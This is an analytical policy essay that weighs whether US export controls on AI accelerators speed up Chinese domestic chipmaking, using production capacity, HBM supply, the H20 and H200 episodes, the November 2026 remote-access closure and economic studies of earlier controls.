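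The controls have gaps where allied governments have not matched them. According to Epoch's survey of chip-stacking tools, US rules cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching vertical connections, but not those of Japan's Tokyo Electron. Machines that bond dies together are mostly uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

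The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would press allied governments to adopt the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Closing the gap in restrictions on bonding tools would threaten Huawei's plan to stack logic dies by 2030, but it would have little effect on the number of Ascend chips made in 2027, which depends on machines that CXMT and SMIC have already installed.

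## Do the controls speed up domestic chips?

Many critics of the controls argue that Washington helps Chinese chipmakers each time it closes a route to Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang repeated the argument in remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he warned that the restrictions could give companies such as Huawei a protected home market in which to develop rival products and standards before competing abroad. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States made the same mistake.

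### Huang, Sacks and Ren

Huang has argued for years that the controls speed up domestic chips. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and blamed them for cutting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95 percent to 50, according to Macao News' *Nvidia's boss says US chip controls have made Chinese tech stronger* (2025). He has a commercial interest in this argument, because Nvidia would sell more if Washington loosened the controls. His claims are also not always consistent. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports that he said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". If China had all the chips it needed, Chinese companies would not have ordered two million H200s the previous winter, and Nvidia would gain little from permission to sell there.

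David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, based a policy on this argument. In July 2025, he defended his administration's decision to let H20 sales resume by saying it was important to take market share away from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He gave the same reason when defending sales of the H200, which he called a "lagging" chip. Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Sacks admitted in an interview that China was turning the chip down because "they want to prop up and subsidize Huawei" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

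In an October 2026 interview with the New York Times, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, credited Trump with forcing Huawei and China into self-reliance and said that it was "only a matter of time" before Chinese chips overtook American ones, according to UDN's *7年後再受紐時專訪 任正非稱超越美國「只是時間問題」*. Huawei's executives call an ornate hallway at its headquarters the "Trump corridor". Ren has good reason to say that the sanctions failed, because Americans might then lift them and Chinese customers and officials like to hear it. In 2019, by contrast, soon after the United States blacklisted Huawei, he said that the company had always needed American chips and would go on buying them even though its own were cheaper, according to a Bulgarian translation on Dir.bg.

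Spelled out, the argument makes five claims:

1. The controls take foreign computing power away from Chinese companies.
2. Those companies order domestic chips instead.
3. Their orders pay for better chips and better software.
4. Chinese chipmakers are short of money and customers more than of machines or memory.
5. Beijing would not have given them the same customers without the American controls.

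The argument fails if any of these is false, and if one is only partly true, the controls help Chinese chipmakers less than the critics think.

### From rented chips to domestic orders

The controls do reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power. AI cloud business worth $12.58 billion has been delayed or cancelled since the remote access rule, according to SemiAnalysis data summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about as much as Huawei expected in May to earn from AI chips in all of 2026. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China".

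Chinese companies will look for other routes. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that some were already trying to reach data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The insiders thought this was risky and doubted that anyone could find clusters large enough to train new models. Companies may be able to keep much of their rented capacity lawfully for recommender systems, but a developer that needs thousands of linked Blackwells has lost its best source.

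The evidence that these companies order domestic chips instead is weaker. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese brokerage Orient Securities that leading developers of language models had indicated they would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster. A developer that depends on Beijing's goodwill has reason to say this whatever it plans to buy. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that Chinese developers still tell Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese AI companies, that they prefer Nvidia.

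A cancelled rental also does not necessarily lead to a domestic order of the same size. Chinese buyers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's weaker workstation cards. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, which would mean buying fewer chips of every make. Start-ups may be unable to buy domestic hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million, according to an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, and another analyst expected companies such as Moonshot to rent from larger rivals. Those rentals would still add to demand for domestic chips, because the larger companies would need hardware to rent out.

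### When the factories are full

A chipmaker can deliver no more chips than customers order and no more than its factories can make. Its output is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

output = min(orders, capacity)

Suppose that Chinese makers can finish 1.8 million accelerators a year and that closing a route sends them 500,000 more orders. The effect depends on how many orders they already had:

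| Orders before | Orders after | Capacity | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.8 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 1.6 million | 2.1 million | 1.8 million | 1.6 million | 1.8 million |
| 2.5 million | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

When factories are partly idle, the market is demand-limited, and the critics are right that closing an indirect route to restricted chips raises domestic output at once. When orders already exceed capacity, the market is capacity-limited, so new orders lengthen the queue and raise prices, and output grows only after someone builds more capacity.

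Production capacity limited China's AI chip market in 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the chip by August. An analyst reported that DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips and that SMIC was at 98 percent of capacity, though that figure probably includes SMIC's many older production lines. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer in Shanghai, doubled its shipments to ByteDance in 2026, partly by giving it chips meant for Iluvatar's own use, a transfer that did not add to China's total output.

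Prices rose as well. According to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026, the Ascend 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the 950DT, nearly twice the price that Epoch AI assumes. If Huawei sold all the 950PRs and 910Cs it is expected to make in 2026 at September's prices instead of January's, it would take in an extra

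(750,000 + 430,000) × 20,000 ≈ 23.6 billion yuan

or about $3.5 billion. The true gain must be smaller, because Huawei sold many of these chips before prices rose and its suppliers took a share. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers buy on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. That explains the 910C and the 950DT better than the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory, so demand must have raised some of these prices too.

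Huawei has bigger constraints than money. An extra $3.5 billion is about 13 percent of what it already spends each year on research and development, and the state plans to spend nearly $300 billion on data centres over five years. Higher prices should matter more to small designers without Huawei's budget. But if they use the money to outbid one another for the same SMIC production lines, it only changes who gets the wafers.

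High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to buy at any price. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its own chips. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output assumes that CXMT and XMC supply enough HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026. If Downing is right, Huawei's output may be lower than that estimate, or a larger share of its HBM may be smuggled. By contrast, SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, according to SemiAnalysis.

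The critics can reply that capacity isn't fixed. A company with a two-year queue of paying customers can finance a factory that a company with idle lines cannot, and investors have already begun to bid up the shares of firms that supply chip factories. This is the strongest part of the case for a long-run effect. But the United States also limits China's access to the machines that new factories need, so extra money buys less capacity there than it would in Taiwan. Triolo thought supply could begin to catch up in 2027, because Chinese companies have had four years to develop replacements for those machines.

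### What customers can improve

More orders can lead chipmakers to improve their chips as well as make more of them, because the size of a product's market affects how much a company invests in it. Studies of the trade war have found this effect when markets shrink. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to American import tariffs filed fewer patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese technology firms filed fewer patents abroad in fields that the United States had restricted, and suggests that the shrinking American market had weakened their incentive to innovate. If losing customers makes Chinese firms innovate less, chipmakers that gain customers should innovate more.

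Software should improve fastest, because a company can fix a program without a new factory. Nvidia's CUDA works directly with the three most popular American frameworks for building AI models, while Huawei's CANN was built around Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that switching between the two causes costly delays, so developers who switch may not want to switch back. ITIF concludes that Washington should press Beijing to let American chips in while Chinese companies still want them.

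This gives the critics a reply that does not depend on capacity. Even if Huawei sells the same number of chips, it learns more when DeepSeek uses them than when a provincial government does. DeepSeek's engineers find faults that ordinary users never encounter, and other companies can then run the improved software. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek to adapt its V4 model to the Ascend before the model's release in April 2026. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered V4 within hours of its release, and the extra demand pushed up the price of the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware.

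The V4 episode also counts against the critics, because it shows that a developer can start using domestic chips while it still has access to Nvidia's. DeepSeek adapted the model for Huawei's chips while Chinese companies could still rent Blackwells in Malaysia, and it had started to train V5 on Ascends before the November closure.

Customers can do much less to improve manufacturing. Their feedback cannot get SMIC an EUV machine, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. So closing a route should help domestic software within months and factory capacity over several years, and it should help chip quality least.

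### What Beijing was going to do anyway

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted AI accelerators as a class in 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The accelerator designer Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. In the 2019 interview, Ren described a "1+1" policy, under which Huawei bought half of its chips from American companies and made the other half itself.

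A comparison of Chinese chip output before and after 2022 therefore overstates the effect of the controls. Suppose that domestic output would have grown from 30 units to 80 under Beijing's policy alone, and that it reaches 100 with the American controls as well. The controls then account for 20 of the 70 units of growth. Nobody knows how much output would really have grown under Beijing's policy alone, so both sides can cite Huawei's rise as proof.

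Supporters of the controls think that figure is too high. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese leaders refuse to "be dependent on the democratic world's technologies" and will build or steal what they need. When Trump opened sales of the H200, the Carnegie Endowment also described China as determined to build its own AI supply chain, and expected the sales to give Chinese AI a real boost.

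The critics can fairly reply that Beijing wanted domestic chips for years, but Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's because they were better. Buyers had a commercial reason to do what Beijing wanted only after Washington showed that it could cut them off. Beijing also imposed its own limits on Nvidia chips after the American H20 ban, possibly in part because it feared another ban. If so, the American controls caused some of the protection that Huawei now gets from its own government. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* adds that case-by-case licensing did not make American supply predictable again, so building on even a permitted chip is risky.

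Claim five holds better for rented chips than for direct sales. Beijing was already keeping out most of the H200s that Washington allowed, so an American ban on those would have changed little. But none of Beijing's reported limits applied to Blackwells rented in Johor. When Washington cut off access to those, Chinese chipmakers gained customers whom Beijing had not restricted. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he saw the closure as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves".

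### The H20, the H200 and the November closure

Washington has changed its policy often enough to provide something like experiments, though none is clean.

The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and promised three months later to allow them again. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished accelerator, so the ban could not have affected output in that time. Every Chinese chip delivered during the ban came from a wafer started before it. Huawei's shipments did nearly double between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about when an effect would appear. But Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20 in August 2025, so domestic makers faced no more competition from it after the reversal than during the ban. Huawei was also using up stockpiled Samsung memory that year. The episode does provide good evidence that buyers turn to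 smugglers, but it is very poor evidence about domestic output.

Sacks treated that summer's events as proof that China had its own chips. In September 2025, after Huawei announced a new chip and Beijing told companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's, he wrote that "China is not desperate for our chips", according to Webull. But Beijing had to give that order because companies wanted the Nvidia chips.

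The H200 provides better evidence, because it shows how China responded when Washington loosened a control. By mid-January 2026 Beijing had told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. So from then until the summer, the American licence was not what kept H200s from most Chinese buyers. That undermines the hope that selling more chips would slow Huawei down, at least while Beijing can refuse them. However, the evidence is mostly second-hand, and Beijing may have been bargaining or put off by the American terms. It also doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to an unconditional offer of Blackwells.

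The refusal probably hurt Chinese AI companies more than it helped Chinese chipmakers. IFP (2026) estimated in March that the licensing rule could allow up to a million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips that China could make that year. That estimate of Chinese production now looks too low, since Epoch expects Huawei alone to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* underestimates China even more, claiming that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. On Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of what Nvidia makes in 2026. Even so, a million H200s would have given Chinese buyers twice the computing power they could get from Huawei alone. Huawei was selling everything it made, so the H200s would have taken few of its sales.

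The November 2026 closure is the strongest intervention, but its results are only weeks old. Chips from wafers that foundries started after 19 November will not reach customers before about July 2027. Share prices are the only quick measure, and they moved in opposite directions. Shares in three Chinese accelerator designers, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, fell on 25 November to their lowest prices since listing, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Five days later, shares in makers of packaging materials and lithography equipment rose by the daily limit of 20 percent.

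This is roughly what we would expect if manufacturing capacity limits the market, since investors marked down companies that need a factory and marked up companies that supply one. But the rule that closed remote access also barred most Chinese designers from TSMC's advanced processes, which would lower the designers' shares even if orders for their chips soared. Rumours about Huawei also moved prices. An investment director quoted by Yicai Global cited market expectations that Huawei could reach a monthly capacity of several hundred thousand of its newest chips. Even 300,000 a month would be 3.6 million a year, about twice what memory supplies seem likely to allow in 2027.

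### Studies of earlier controls

Economists disagree about how earlier American controls affected innovation in Chinese companies. The two most detailed studies are *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper. Four others cover the Entity List: Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024); *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (2024); *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang); and *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster.

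| Study | Control and sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses; importers of 59 controlled products, data to 2013 | Compares them with importers of 18 products that BIS dropped from the draft | R&D spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List; 182 listed firms found in patent data | Compares them with similar unlisted firms | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
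| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity lists; Chinese firms | Difference-in-differences | R&D intensity up 16.58% in the next year; little or negative effect on output |
| Anwar and colleagues | Entity List; listed firms and their industries | Matching and difference-in-differences | More innovation in both |
| Yu and colleagues | Entity List; companies on the stock market, 2010–2017 | Regression on company data | Less innovation at first, more R&D in the long run |
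| *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* | Entity List; Chinese and American suppliers | Share prices and difference-in-differences | Chinese suppliers' shares up 3.48%, and more innovation among them |

A difference-in-differences study compares how two groups change after an event, which cancels out any trend common to both. This matters for China, where patenting was rising quickly everywhere. Liu and colleagues had an unusually good comparison group in the 18 products that BIS had planned to control and then dropped. The value of controlled goods imported from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and firms did not make up the loss from other countries.

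Their most striking result is that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361 percent more patent applications in related technologies after the rule, but the baseline was very low. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm each year, which implies a baseline of about 0.02, or one application per firm every fifty years. After the rule, it was about one every eleven years. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule, so firms that had innovated successfully and won customers may be over-represented. The increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant when they compared more closely matched firms.

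Cao and colleagues found the opposite for companies that the United States had blacklisted by name, whose patenting fell. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Among firms that had not, both total and high-technology patents rose. Patenting also rose modestly in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned fields, and fell in fields that use the sanctioned fields' technology.

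The studies agree more on how controls affect domestic suppliers than on how they affect the companies targeted. A company tends to gain when its customers lose a foreign supplier, but it may well suffer when it loses its own. Huawei is in both positions. Controls on Nvidia chips send it customers, as the 2007 rule did for Chinese suppliers, while controls on HBM, foundries and machines restrict its own supply. The studies support the critics far more on the first kind of control than on the second.

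These studies are a weak guide to how large the effect would be for accelerators. Patents measure attempts at invention, and a company can file one without being able to manufacture anything. In one study, R&D intensity rose, partly because of government subsidies, but innovation output did not. The 2007 rule also covered machinery, electrical goods and other products. A Chinese firm could probably make substitutes for many of them with ordinary factory equipment, whereas making an accelerator requires some of the most closely controlled machines in the world.

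### Whether leaks hurt Huawei

Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's Ascends, but they take almost no customers from domestic chipmakers while the chipmakers' factories are full. If buyers want 2.5 million chips and domestic makers can deliver 1.8 million, smuggled and rented chips could fill the remaining 700,000 orders before any domestic chip went unsold. They do hold down the price Huawei can charge, which leaves it with somewhat less to invest.

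Leaks may even create demand for domestic chips. DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips, and cloud companies then turned to Huawei for chips to run it. According to HeadTopics, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims far-fetched. If the report is right and the model was V4, smuggled Nvidia chips helped Huawei sell Ascends.

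The best argument against the critics is that indirect access lets Chinese AI companies, which are Huawei's future customers, stay competitive and keep their paying users while domestic chips mature. Shortages make both harder. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and in mid-November DeepSeek began to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read so that it could use more of its computing for training. A company that turns users away has less money to spend on chips, including Huawei's. On this view, ending indirect access completely would hurt Chinese AI at once and Chinese chipmakers a little later, even if the chipmakers got more orders in between.

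The argument that leaks do little harm to domestic chipmakers is weaker for software, where they need the most demanding users now. While a leading laboratory uses rented Blackwells, its engineers are not improving Huawei's CANN software. The argument will also grow weaker for chips. If CXMT and SMIC expand as planned, capacity could exceed orders towards 2030. Smuggled Nvidia chips that are three or four years ahead would then take sales from domestic makers, and leaks that cost Huawei almost nothing in 2026 could cost it a good deal by the end of the decade.

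Leaks of components have a different effect, because Huawei buys them. It uses smuggled HBM in chips it could not otherwise finish, so when the factories are short of memory, each stack that American enforcement stops directly reduces domestic output.
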